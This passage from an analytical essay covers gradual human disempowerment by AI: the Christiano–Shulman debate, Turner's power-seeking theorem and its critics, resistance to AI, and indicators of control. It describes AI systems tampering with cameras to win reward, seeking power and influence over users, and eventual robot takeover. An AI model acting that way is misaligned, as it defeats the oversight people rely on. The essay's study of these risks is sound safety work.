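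Oberman's guarantee also covers only one relationship at a time. An outside regulator could limit reliance, but regulators may themselves rely on the same advisers. Oberman leaves open whether any limit would hold across a whole society, the case where the model would matter most for step 5.

### Whether a half-controlled society could last

Christiano and Carl Shulman had a long exchange in the comments under *What failure looks like* about Christiano's story of people slowly losing control to proxies. Shulman thought Christiano's wording misled readers into believing that no robot army would ever seize power. A journalist at Vox had read it that way.

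Christiano replied that misspecified goals alone would probably not lead AI systems to kill people, because developers could train against anything that looks terrible on video. The damage would instead lie in complicated facts "beyond human comprehension".

Shulman pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere described how such training could fail. A system rewarded for good-looking video might tamper with the camera, which is often easier than improving what the camera sees. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering include intermediate steps that hint at what is going on. A weaker AI could recognise the hints and give the system a low reward. Christiano expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

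Shulman's main objection was that such a middle state would be unstable. Shulman argued that if people still have fairly trustworthy AI, they will immediately use it to build better AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they can no longer do so, they will keep losing control over the future until they have lost nearly all of it. Shulman allowed for one stable mixture, in which some countries are taken over by AI systems while others keep control of their AI systems. In Shulman's example, the United States and China are taken over by their own AI systems and Japan is not.

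The two disagreed less about the ending than this suggests. Christiano accepted that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, because AI would be advancing so fast by then. He had concentrated on the earlier stage because people's last chance to prevent the outcome comes well before robots are killing everyone.

If they are right, disempowerment without hostile AI may be only a stage in which people lose the ability to respond to the hostile AI that comes next. This is an important limit on the argument, but the stage would still matter.

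Shulman's case for repair is less convincing. It assumes that people who can undo a bad proxy will do so. Facebook could always have stopped rewarding angry reactions, yet it took about three years to do so. Better AI would help people find a fault and design a remedy, but they would still have to agree that there was a fault and overrule those who profited from it. A middle state could last as long as they failed to agree.

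### Why power helps with almost any goal

Shulman's pessimistic case is easier to accept if capable systems tend to gather power whatever their objective. Alex Turner and colleagues formalised this idea mathematically in 2021. According to Oberman's summary, they proved that for most reward functions, the best policy is to seek situations that keep more options open.

Suppose an agent can go through a left-hand door to one possible outcome or a right-hand door to nine. If we give all ten outcomes random values in the same way, the best one will be behind the right-hand door nine times in ten. Being switched off is like the left-hand door because it leaves the agent with one outcome, while having money or control is like the right-hand door because it leaves many. An agent with a randomly chosen goal would therefore usually do better by staying on and gaining resources, even if it valued neither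 for its own sake.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that this conclusion depends on the assumed distribution of rewards, and Christian Tarsney has made a similar criticism. The theorem concerns what is common among possible goals, but the danger depends on which goals training produces, and nobody trains AI systems by drawing their goals at random. Suppose training gave 95 per cent of systems a goal that they could best achieve by finishing a task and then stopping. At most 5 per cent would then prefer the right-hand door, even though there are still nine outcomes behind it.

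Thorstad's criticism removes a general reason to expect AI systems to seek power, but it doesn't show that real systems don't. Oberman's example of the adviser doesn't depend on an assumption about most goals, because the adviser is rewarded for approval, which companies do use in training. If the adviser gives enough weight to future approval, that reward alone gives it a reason to gain influence over the user. It would count as hostile AI only if it made people dependent in order to steer them later, and not if it did so merely because training had reinforced messages that people come back for. In experiments, some models have worked out what their graders reward, but the experiments haven't shown that such models generally plan to gain power.

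### Strikes, riots and other resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (August 2026) rejects the idea that people would lose control so quietly. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people almost as onlookers, even though disruptive technology has repeatedly led people to organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

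Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than in these examples because many of the people losing work would be highly skilled and better placed to organise. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely. The European Union, for example, has stronger traditions of regulation and social security than the United States.

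Jedlička's *social singularity* is a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists. It works like a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, if enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might force governments to stop or redirect it.

The best reply comes from Kulveit and colleagues' own account of how economies, states and cultures affect one another. They argue that these connections do not inherently favour human interests. Voters can use the state to restrain companies, but companies can also use their money to influence it. Even a successful reform can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but depend for it on a government that no longer depends on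 their taxes.

People would have the most bargaining power early on, when the damage was smallest and hardest to prove. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so they would become less effective as AI replaced workers, and riots are less effective against automated surveillance and police. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect even in an economy that still needed workers.

Jedlička concedes much of this. A government that suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and a gradual scenario could unfold as described for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The critique is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline less likely, but not a reason to expect recovery. It also gives little indication of how probable each outcome is.

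Jedlička's objection is stronger against Kulveit and colleagues' argument about labour than against their argument about proxies. Someone who loses a job knows it, and many others in the same position would want to do something about it. But a voter whose adviser has gradually shaped their opinions may feel no grievance.

### What could serve as an early warning

If people are gradually losing influence, some signs should appear before the loss becomes irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, and Sahoo adds some for government offices, but each indicator can mislead in an obvious way.

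| Possible measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Whether the economy still needs human work | It doesn't show who makes the decisions |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Whether managers still direct their firms | A manager may approve every decision without reading it |
| Share of popular books, films and news that AI mainly creates | Who shapes culture | People may still choose the message |
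| Complexity of legislation | Whether citizens can understand the law | Laws were complicated long before AI |
| How often officials challenge AI recommendations | Whether they still exercise judgement | They may challenge less because the advice has improved |

Goodhart's law also applies to measures of human control. If a regulator penalised companies for letting AI make major decisions, the companies could hire people to sign whatever the AI recommended. The measure would improve without anyone regaining control.

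A more direct approach is to measure what people can achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals they could achieve if they wanted to. For each possible goal, the measure takes the person's chance of achieving it, reduced if success would take a long time. It squares these numbers, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. Someone who could certainly achieve any one of eight goals without delay has a power of 3. If each goal had only a 50% chance of success, the person's power would be 1.

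This measure could detect a loss that income misses, since someone might become richer while being able to reliably bring about fewer things. The formula can also combine many people's power, giving more weight to those with the least. But it requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people and AI systems will behave, so it is more practical for a simulation than for a country. Heitzig and Potham have left testing to a companion paper.

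None of these measures directly shows whether people could take back control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss of control becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

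An organisation could test this by occasionally working without its AI systems. A tax office, for example, might have its staff decide a week's appeals without the software, then compare their decisions with the software's. If the staff could no longer do the work, the office would find out, perhaps while it still employed someone who could teach them.
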